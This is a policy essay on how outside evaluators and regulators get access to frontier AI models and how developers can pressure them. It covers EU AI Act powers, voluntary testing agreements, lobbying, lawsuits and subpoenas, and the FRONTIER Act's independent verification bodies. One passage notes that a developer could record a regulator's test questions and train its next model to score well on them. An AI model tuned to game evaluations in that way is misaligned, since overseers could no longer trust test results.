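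2. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that the Act makes the company keep, plus any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The request must specify the information and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. The company remains responsible for answers its lawyers give.
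3. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the information from the second stage is insufficient to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including its source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the work.
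4. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives a deficient answer or fails to provide access. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company first sees the preliminary findings and can reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The words "incomplete" and "negligently" make this a strong safeguard against selective reporting. If the Commission asks for every run of a test and the company sends only the best one, officials do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The maximum fine is also large enough to matter, at €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

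A request must specify what information it seeks. A company asked for "the results" of a test may argue that one result satisfies the request, so officials need to know enough about testing to ask about repeated runs, abandoned versions and changes of method. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 provides for unannounced visits or private interviews with staff. When the AI Office is assessing compliance, it can test the model only after finding the paperwork insufficient, which favours a company whose paperwork looks complete.

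The power to fine has applied only since 2 August 2026. The Commission must first make a request, wait for the deadline, and hear the company's reply, so a quick fine was never likely. Public fines are a poor measure of how much officials use these powers, because a company that expects a fine may hand over the documents during the dialogue, and the public may never hear about it.

### Access by agreement

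The British and American institutes rely on the developers' consent. The US Commerce Department's testing centre made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, covering major new models before and after release. Hatheway reported that the centre announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. METR also tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Developers often refuse full access to their models and training data to organisations they have no relationship with.

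These agreements have quickly produced real testing without years of legislation, but the developer can limit three things that determine how much the testers learn.

A developer may hand over a model shortly before launch, and testers who run out of time will report that they found no dangerous ability when they might have found one with another month. If the company keeps training the model after the tests, the results describe a version it never released. Testers who receive only the public version, with its safeguards on, may learn more about the safeguards than about the model. The developer may also control what testers publish. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required the right to review and approve the text. METR was right to disclose this, but an evaluator in that position still has to write with the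 company's approval in mind.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by embedding outside evaluators in their companies. This could solve the problem of time, because an embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and see failed runs as they happen. The arrangement resembles the NRC's resident inspectors, and section 50.70 is a good standard for judging what the companies deliver. The regulator employs the resident inspector, who has the same access as the plant's staff and a room where they can speak to her privately. The plant's owner cannot remove her for an unwelcome finding.

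An embedded evaluator who lacks those protections would be closer to a consultant. The company will have kept its promise only when evaluators are at work with access to test logs and unreleased models, under published terms covering who pays them, whom they may tell about a danger, and what happens if the company wants them to leave. Even good terms would remain voluntary unless a law or an enforceable contract backed them, and a company is most likely to regret its promise when the evaluators find an expensive problem.

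### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Developers have two reasonable arguments for restricting access. First, a rival could profit from leaked test results or training methods. Second, model weights are even more sensitive, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards, and every additional person with access adds some risk of theft.

The nuclear industry raised the first objection, about trade secrets, when the NRC proposed resident inspectors. The NRC replied that the law already required federal employees to protect confidential business information, and that it screened every inspection report before publication. A similar answer would work for AI, and the EU's AI Act already requires the authorities that apply it to keep information confidential. Trade secrecy is a much better reason to restrict what a regulator publishes than to restrict what it can see.

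The security argument is harder to dismiss, because a regulator that kept copies of every frontier model would be a major target for spies, but regulators seldom need copies. Officials can test a model on the developer's own machines, which keeps the weights on site, and the law can require officials to pass security checks. Stein and colleagues treat sensitive information as a reason to use public auditors, who can get security clearances more easily than private ones. In their example of cybersecurity at American nuclear plants, public bodies and the plants' own staff both collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it.

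If a regulator tests a model on the developer's machines, the company could record the questions and train its next model to answer them well. The regulator could reduce this risk by holding some tests back and changing others each time. It could also use a sealed system that neither side can observe alone, although that would be slower and more expensive. Test logs and internal emails do not raise these problems, and security is a poor excuse for withholding them.

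Inspectors' access can also be challenged under the US Constitution. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. A commenter argued that the resident inspectors' access was unconstitutional for the same reason. The NRC answered that every nuclear licensee has consented in advance to lawful inspections. AI developers hold no such licence, but a law could require one and make inspection a condition of it. If a law only told inspectors to turn up unannounced, they might need a warrant first.

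### Whether expertise matters more than legal powers

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant case is strong evidence that access is of little use to an inspector who cannot interpret what she sees. Even a well-drafted access clause would not have helped the resident inspector understand what the rust meant. This might seem to suggest that governments should hire experts first and draft access clauses later.

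A regulator can lose expertise quickly while the clauses remain, as the NRC recently has. One of its commissioners told senators in May 2026 that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and gained only 59 (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). Many of those who left were senior specialists. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) reported that the NRC also proposed to cut its annual inspection hours by 40%, although officials said this would not affect the resident inspectors, typically two at each plant. An NRC employee told Nilsen that federal inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find".

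Legal powers can change too. In July the NRC proposed to rewrite large parts of its reactor rules, including the part that contains section 50.70 (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September questioned whether the agency had properly considered the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight. But the agency has to publish a rule change and invite comments, while experts can leave with little public notice.

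AI oversight bodies lack different things in different jurisdictions. By 2024, Britain's institute had recruited dozens of researchers, while its American counterpart had about a dozen staff, according to Araujo and colleagues. The British experts can still examine only what developers agree to show them, so a legal right of access would probably help their institute more than further hiring. The American centre needs both access and staff. The EU's AI Office already has the right to demand information, and its results will depend more on whether it has people who know what to ask for. The same would be true in the United States under the FRONTIER Act's access clause.

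Computing power is easier to provide than expertise. A regulator that accepts free computing credits from a developer depends on the developer's goodwill, and critics of METR might say the same of it. But nuclear plants have to give inspectors a heated, rent-free office, and nobody regards this as a favour because the plants have no choice. A law could likewise require developers to supply enough computing time for any test the regulator orders, and let the regulator decide how to use it.

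A well-drafted law can also make up for some of the regulator's missing expertise. A developer's own engineers usually know best which results should worry an outsider. The law could require them to give the regulator the strongest evidence that a model is unsafe, explain what it might mean, and sign the explanation, with penalties for leaving out anything important. At Davis-Besse, such a rule would have required the company to explain what the rust might mean. The regulator would still need someone who can recognise a weak explanation, but that is easier than finding the right photograph among thousands and realising what it shows.

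## Lobbying, lawsuits and threats to leave: pressure that is mostly lawful

A developer that must hand over its worst test results can still dispute what they mean, lobby legislators and challenge the regulator's orders in court. Any of these can wear down a small agency, but a non-interference duty that banned them would make the agency's bad decisions much harder to correct.

### The right to petition

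The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government. Courts have defined much of what this right means for companies in antitrust cases, under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. Railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and the truckers sued. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not forbid the campaign, even though the railroads wanted to damage their competitors. In 1965 it gave the same protection to lobbying of executive officials. Courts have since extended the doctrine to other kinds of claim, so there would be many precedents against a law that punished a developer for lobbying against its regulator.

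The main exception is for shams. In *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), film studios sued the operators of a resort hotel for copyright infringement, and the operators replied that the suit was a sham meant to hurt their business. The Supreme Court held that a lawsuit can lose its protection only if no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win it. If so, the court then asks whether the company was trying to hurt a competitor through the process itself, for example through cost and delay, regardless of the result. The studios had probable cause to sue, so they kept their immunity.

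This exception would have to be changed to protect a regulator, because a regulator isn't anyone's competitor. A legislature could penalise a hopeless lawsuit that a developer brought only to tie up the regulator's staff. But the suit that Fannie Mae's lawyer proposed against OFHEO in 2004 would have been lawful if it had a realistic chance of succeeding, however much trouble it caused.

Companies have less protection when they mislead a tribunal than when they mislead a legislature. The article *Noerr-Pennington* notes this difference in immunity and adds that agencies often do both kinds of work. An AI regulator would both write general rules and decide individual developers' cases, so its statute should make clear which procedure applies. IR Global's *What is Noerr-Pennington Immunity and Is this Doctrine a Defense* explains that a company cannot use protected petitioning to shield separate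 coercive conduct.

### Private contacts during a case

Legislators can regulate how a company makes its argument without banning the argument. In formal agency hearings, Section 557(d) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code bars interested outsiders and the officials deciding the case from communicating privately about its merits. An official who receives a forbidden message must put it on the public record, along with a memorandum of anything said aloud, according to the Office of the Federal Register's text.

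The rule binds the company as well as the official, unlike the GDPR's rule on outside influence. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, if a party knowingly breaks the ban, the agency can require it to show why it should not lose its case as a result. A developer applying for a licence would therefore risk being refused one, which probably matters more to it than a fine. The duty to publish is a closer precedent for a log of contacts than the monitoring in the EU's electricity directive, although it covers only prohibited contacts.

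The ban begins no later than the official notice of a hearing, and earlier if the person knows a notice is coming. It does not cover routine model tests when no hearing is planned, and such tests are most of what AI overseers currently do.

Most American rulemaking also falls outside section 557(d), because agencies usually make rules by publishing a draft and inviting written comments. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court tried to extend similar limits to this process. *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (Nathanson, 1977) summarizes the opinion as saying that once an agency had proposed a rule, officials and interested persons should discuss its merits only in public meetings or in letters placed on the public file. The same court later retreated from this position. ACUS, the federal body that studies how agencies work, notes that agencies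 commonly meet stakeholders individually and exchange emails with technical experts.

It seems sensible to ban private contact on the merits when an AI regulator is deciding one developer's case, and to allow it with prompt disclosure when the regulator is writing general rules. A statute that relies on outside assessors should also specify in advance which of their conversations with the regulator must go on the record. When the federal energy regulator tried to let private market monitors speak to its decision-makers off the record, a trade association of power suppliers challenged it in court (the case is on FindLaw).

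### What lobbying registers reveal

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report each quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised and which institutions they contacted. From July to September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each company's highest quarterly figure yet, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group POGO put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a tax-law definition of lobbying, which the other two companies did not use.

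These sums are small by the standards of the industry but large compared with the money for oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta alone spent $7.1 million in the first three months of the year. At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together would spend about $14.6 million a year on lobbying, well above CAISSI's $10 million budget.

The amounts don't show what the companies wanted. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of stricter rules, and OpenAI's lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act in September, according to a Washington Examiner report cited by the newsletter amuseonx. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told Infobae that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. A company may support regulation because it expects to cope with it better than its rivals.

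Lobbying registers reveal more about pressure on legislators than on regulators. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that OpenAI contacted the Commerce Department, among other bodies, and that its lobbying covered topics including cybersecurity assessments of frontier models. CAISI is part of that department, but the public can't tell whether OpenAI spoke to a policy adviser about a bill or to an evaluator about a test of its own model. A register would show this only if it named the office contacted and the case discussed.

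### Money against the authors of AI bills

Wealthy people in the industry have also tried to defeat legislators who wrote AI laws. The best-known target is Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a political committee whose funders include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $8 million against him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 by about four points.

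Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported that the committee's leaders had accused Bores of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back the whole country's AI industry. They say they want one national framework, with protections for children and consumers, instead of separate state laws.

It is hard to know whether the money beat Bores. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that committees favouring AI safety spent well over twice as much to help him, while former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to help the winner, Micah Lasher. In his victory speech, Lasher disowned both sides' AI money.

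The November election results were no clearer. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, but many had safe seats. Public First, a rival network funded partly by Anthropic, won 10 of 17. Its winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote the AI laws of California and Colorado, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Brockman had already dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected to its campaign against Bores.

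A committee can affect the law without winning many races, because other legislators can see what happened to Bores and decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. Blocking a bill in Congress is also much easier than passing one.

Campaign spending puts pressure on legislators, who are supposed to answer to the public and can respond with campaigns of their own. An official deciding whether a model meets a legal standard should ignore how popular the decision will be, and she has no campaign fund. Pressure on legislators can still reach a regulator, as the Fannie Mae case showed. Elected enforcers can be pressured even more directly. Californians elect the Attorney General who enforces the state's frontier AI law, so a developer's executives could lawfully pay for advertisements against the person investigating them. American free-speech law makes this hard to forbid. The state could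 instead let career staff decide whether to open a case and require the Attorney General to publish reasons for overruling them.

### Suing the regulator

A developer must be able to challenge a regulator's decision in court, but the law can limit how much delay a weak challenge causes. It can do this through rules on how soon the developer must sue, whether the decision applies in the meantime, and how closely the judge re-examines the regulator's work. In the EU, a company generally has two months to ask the courts to annul a European Commission decision, which stays in force unless a court suspends it.

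American courts normally ask whether an agency's decision was reasonable given the evidence it had, so a judge should not overturn a finding about a model just because another expert disagrees. But since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Developers therefore have more reason to sue over the meaning of terms such as "catastrophic risk", and precise definitions are more valuable to the regulator.

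### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

The most disputed legal tactic an AI developer has used so far targeted private groups rather than officials. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. In 2025, while defending that suit, OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, on at least seven non-profits that had criticised the restructuring. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI demanded a list of all donors and every document about OpenAI's governance from the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee. It also demanded that Encode, a group with three full-time staff that had worked on California's frontier AI law, SB 53, produce its communications about that bill.

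Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, that its funding was not fully disclosed, and that subpoenas are a normal way to gather evidence. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes a letter in which OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted the main developers from key requirements.

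OpenAI was defending a real lawsuit, which it won in May 2026 because a jury found that Musk had sued too late, as Banker.bg's *OpenAI спечели делото срещу Илон Мъск* (2026) reported. It was also reasonable to ask whether a rival was paying the groups, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI demanded Encode's communications about SB 53. The judge handling the evidence had said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering its permission after seeing the scope of OpenAI's requests. Encode refused to hand anything over and, by October, had heard nothing more.

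The subpoenas still burdened the groups. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, but Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that insurers then refused to cover his group, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute. OpenAI also sought confidential conversations with its former employees. This matters to regulators because engineers who fear that a company will obtain their messages to a watchdog may say less to anyone, including officials.

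### Laws against suits meant to silence critics

The EU's Directive 2024/1069 protects people who speak on matters of public interest, such as journalists, campaigners and researchers, from abusive civil lawsuits, but only in cases with a cross-border element. A court can dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, make the claimant deposit money to cover the defendant's costs, and penalise a claimant who abuses the process. Member states had until May 2026 to put the directive into national law.

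The directive could help an independent evaluator whom a developer sued for publishing an unflattering test result. It excludes administrative matters, so a regulator defending an order could not use it. If a developer sued an official personally, the official would normally rely on immunity instead.

The directive would also have been poorly suited to OpenAI's subpoenas, even in a European dispute. OpenAI never sued Encode or the Midas Project, so there was no claim against them to dismiss. The recipient of an excessive subpoena in an American federal case has to ask the court to narrow or cancel it, which costs money. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. Courts could make such payment a condition whenever a large company demands documents from a small organisation outside the lawsuit.

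### Threats to leave

A company can also threaten to withhold its product. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

Facebook carried out a similar threat. In February 2021 it blocked news for its Australian users over a bill that would make it pay publishers, and the block also took down pages belonging to health departments and emergency services. Within a week the government agreed to amend the bill, and Facebook agreed to restore news. Parliament still passed the amended law. Canada passed a comparable law in 2023 and kept it after Facebook's owner, Meta, began blocking news there.

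A government can hardly force a company to sell a chatbot, and a company's warning that a rule is impossible to follow may be true. But lawmakers can make the threat to leave less useful. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so moving its headquarters from Paris to Texas would not exempt a company unless it also gave up its European customers. Small countries have smaller markets to withhold and would do better to adopt common rules with their neighbours. A government that uses a developer's models in its own hospitals and ministries should also have a second supplier and a contract that requires long notice before the service ends. Otherwise the company can threaten to cut off the service while the government is trying to regulate it.

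### When advice becomes pressure

Regulators need to hear from companies. Refusing contact would keep them independent, but they would often make mistakes. An evaluator may use an outdated version of a model, misread a log, or demand a safeguard that makes another danger worse, and the developer's engineers may be the only people who notice.

Officials can abuse their powers too. In October 2026 a court blocked a subpoena from West Virginia's Attorney General to environmentalist non-profits, according to Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026). In AI, the US government stopped the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 by imposing export controls. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, complained that even written policy takes the form of letters to one company instead of rules that apply to everyone, as the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός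 Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reported. Without a published rule to read, a company has to talk to officials. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the industry's lobbying is why there are informal signals instead of enforceable rules. Both could be right, and clear general rules would answer both complaints.

Whether a company is advising an official or pressuring her depends less on its tone than on whether it gives her a reason that the law allows her to consider. An angry letter that points out a real error is advice, and a company can apply pressure over a friendly lunch. If the statute requires her to decide only whether a model can help someone build a weapon, she can consider evidence about the test but not the 500 jobs that depend on the launch. The company can raise the jobs with the legislature, which may decide that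 the standard should include them.

A second check is to put developers' letters to the regulator on a public file, with any trade secrets removed. A developer that believes an evaluator misread a graph loses little by saying so publicly. It would be much less willing to publish a threat that the evaluator will never work in the industry again.

Some cases remain difficult under both tests. Suppose a developer tells the regulator, openly and accurately, that it will sue if an order goes ahead and that the case will take three years. The developer has a right to sue, and the regulator should know how strong the case is. But if the regulator can afford only one lawsuit of that length, it may withdraw a sound order because of the cost. A reserve fund for litigation would let it judge the threat by the quality of the developer's argument. Banning such warnings would not help, because the regulator's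 lawyers could predict the lawsuit and its length themselves.

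## What AI laws and bills contain, and what they leave out

The two most detailed American proposals on frontier AI specify at length what a developer must publish and whom it must give access to, but they contain almost nothing to stop the developer from punishing or rewarding the people who get that access.

The first is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which would make the biggest developers hire a licensed IVO. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it. The latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is its referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026. The second is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it in October. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as an early, private draft.

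Neither bill is likely to pass soon. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by late September. Unpassed bills lapse in early January 2027, when a new Congress takes over with Democratic majorities in both chambers. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects those majorities to press for frontier safety rules, though divided government leaves the scope and timing uncertain. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wants "robust third-party evaluation requirements" and that the Republican Ted Cruz hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk. Legislators will probably redraft these bills in 2027, which would be a good time to fill the gaps.

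| Protection | FRONTIER Act: licensed IVOs | FRONTIER Act: compliance auditors | Anthropic's draft, as reported | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on interference | None | None | None reported | No general ban on pressure from companies |
| Removal protection | None | None | None reported | None specific to AI officials |
| Funding | Developer hires the IVO | Developer pays | Developer may pay | National governments must provide adequate resources; the Commission funds the AI Office |
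| Conflicts of interest | IVO must show independence from the industry | No shared financial interest; no pay that depends on results | No pay that depends on results | National authorities must be impartial |
| Access | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Similar, but the developer may restrict notes and copies | Regular outside evaluation | Documents and model access on request |
| Immunity | For losses from a catastrophe | None | None reported | Commission staff have immunity for official acts under a separate protocol |
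| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same | None reported | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Licensing the assessor

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Only very large developers need an IVO, which must examine the models they release and those they use internally.

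A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. The Under Secretary must first find that the applicant has "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" and that every part of its assessment plan is adequate. The bill doesn't define independence, and leaves the details to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure, due within 180 days. It is therefore unclear whether an IVO that earned all its income from three developers would qualify.

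The rules on losing a licence are better designed. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a material change compromises its independence, or if models it verified turn out not to control catastrophic risk adequately. In the second case, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that plays down a problem to please its client therefore risks its whole business.

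A developer could also try to get a strict IVO's licence revoked. One ground for revocation is that new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete, and because tests in this field become outdated quickly, a developer could make that complaint about almost any IVO. The official who decides owes her job to the Commerce Secretary. Expert panels may advise her, and general administrative law usually gives a licence holder notice and a chance to correct the problem, but the bill adds no safeguard against a revocation that a developer has lobbied for.

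The developer chooses its own IVO, but the bill orders the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this requirement as a sign that Congress has learned from finance. GAO could reveal that IVOs were competing for developers by being lenient, but it could only recommend a remedy.

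### What an IVO can see and whom it tells

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer may impose security rules, but only "narrowly tailored" ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe in its report any material limit on what it could examine, including limits the developer imposed.

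The bill gives the IVO access to test a model but gives Commerce officials no matching right. Officials can demand the IVO's unredacted report and the supporting materials, but if the IVO never looked for a particular danger, they may have no evidence about it. They can order a further assessment, including one to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This resembles the repeat measurements in the Gujarat experiment, but those were random and routine, whereas here an official has to decide to order one.

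Reporting follows a timetable:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing how it will respond to the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own account, with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

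Sending both copies at once prevents the developer from suppressing a finished report. The developer can still argue over a draft, because the rule covers only the final version. The IVO's later opinion also reaches the government through the developer, although the developer could be fined for misrepresenting it. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report to both recipients at once.

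### No rule against pressing or dismissing an IVO

None of the bill's nine sections forbids a developer from threatening an IVO, rewarding it for a mild report or dismissing it for a harsh one. The bill does forbid an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission, but like the GDPR's rule on outside influence, this binds the party under pressure rather than the one applying it. The bill also does not protect employees of the IVO or the developer from retaliation.

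A very large developer must always have an IVO, and going without one could cost it $1 million a day. But the bill would let it replace its IVO with a more lenient one without explaining the change. When American public companies replace a financial auditor, they must promptly disclose the change, report recent disagreements, and ask the departing auditor for a letter stating whether it accepts their account. Congress could adopt almost the same wording for IVOs.

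### The looser rules for compliance auditors

Large developers must also hire a compliance auditor every year. Each tier keeps the duties of the tier below it, so a very large developer needs both an auditor and an IVO. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its own published safety framework, while the IVO judges whether that framework is good enough.

Auditors must demonstrate competence but do not need a licence. The developer may stop them from taking notes or making copies, and does not have to tailor those restrictions narrowly. The auditor's report goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send a copy to the government. The drafting is inconsistent about what officials may read. Two paragraphs entitle the Under Secretary to a redacted copy of the audit, while a general rule in the same section requires the developer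 to send her an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

However, auditors have better protection than IVOs in two respects. Section 4(c) bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids the developer to make the auditor's pay depend on the results. The section on IVOs contains neither rule, so a developer could offer an IVO a bonus for a favourable assessment unless the Under Secretary's regulations prohibited it.

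This is probably an oversight, since an IVO's judgement matters more than an auditor's. The regulations would very likely close the gap, but a later Under Secretary could reopen it, so the ban belongs in the statute. Even a statutory ban would not stop a developer from replacing a strict assessor the next year.

### Immunity against the wrong people

The bill shields a licensed IVO from all claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed materializes. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. An IVO that met its obligations and followed the department's guidance cannot, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

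That immunity stops the victims of a disaster from suing a careless assessor, but an assessor worried about its next contract has more to fear from the developer that hired it. If an IVO reported that a model was dangerous and the developer sued over lost sales or a leaked trade secret, no catastrophe would have occurred, so the immunity would not seem to apply.

It would be better to reverse the two. An assessor that reports a danger in good faith should be immune from the developer's claims, and a developer that sues and loses should pay the assessor's legal costs. There is also a reasonable case for some protection from victims' claims, because nobody would insure a small non-profit against a billion-dollar disaster. A cap on damages would address that concern while keeping a careless IVO liable up to the cap.

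### Who can stop a model

An IVO that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need her agreement.

The Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress probably could not protect her from dismissal at will. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in the June draft that preceded the bill, which would have had the Secretary appoint the head of the government's testing centre. Under the bill, a developer trying to avoid an order would need to persuade only the Secretary, or the President, who can dismiss the Secretary.

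Once the Secretary issues an order, the bill protects it well against delay. A provisional order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. Until the Secretary makes it final, courts may hear only constitutional challenges to it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it based on new findings. A lawsuit doesn't suspend it, and a court may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A developer would therefore gain little by threatening years of litigation.

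The Secretary must publish final orders and the reasons for withdrawing one, and must notify Congress of every order within three days. But he does not have to explain a decision against issuing an order, even if an IVO has referred an imminent danger and the company's chief executive called him before he decided. Requiring him to tell Congress about each referral, with reasons for any refusal, would fix this weakness with little extra work.

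The bill is far more careful to protect developers from government pressure. It makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer facing informal restrictions could sue. That seems a fair response to the improvised controls of June 2026, but assessors have no equivalent right when a developer pressures them.

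Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department would approve advanced models before release and could order dangerous systems offline, and that some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Those powers go well beyond the FRONTIER Act's, but the department would also depend on the President, who can fire cabinet secretaries at will.

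### What the fines would cost

A developer that denies its IVO access faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A firm at the bill's threshold has revenue of $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would take about 22% of its daily revenue.

In August 2026 a source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. The same fine would take about 0.6% of that daily revenue. A company of that size that refused access for 30 days would owe $30 million and take in about $5.3 billion. Counting only revenue, the company would gain from refusing if doing so protected even 1% of that month's sales, for instance by hiding a flaw that would have delayed a launch.

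The fines could be a heavier burden than their share of revenue suggests, because revenue is not profit and a company might break several rules at once. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to comply. But a fixed fine soon deters less in an industry growing this fast, and the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the revenue thresholds but not the fines.

Defying an emergency order carries a higher penalty of $10 million a day, about 5.6% of revenue at the same rate. Wilful violators also risk up to ten years in prison. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.95 billion, more than five years of American fines for refusing access.

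### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. They would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the outcome.

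The draft has two protections that the FRONTIER Act lacks. It bans pay that depends on results for these evaluators, whereas the Act's ban covers only compliance auditors. Baker Botts notes that it also requires developers to protect whistleblowers. But the journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who can certify themselves, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. He also called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

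Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* treats any payment from developers to evaluators as a conflict of interest. The same objection applies to IVOs, although a licensing agency could at least reject an assessor that depended too heavily on one client. A register without entry standards would offer little basis for doing so.

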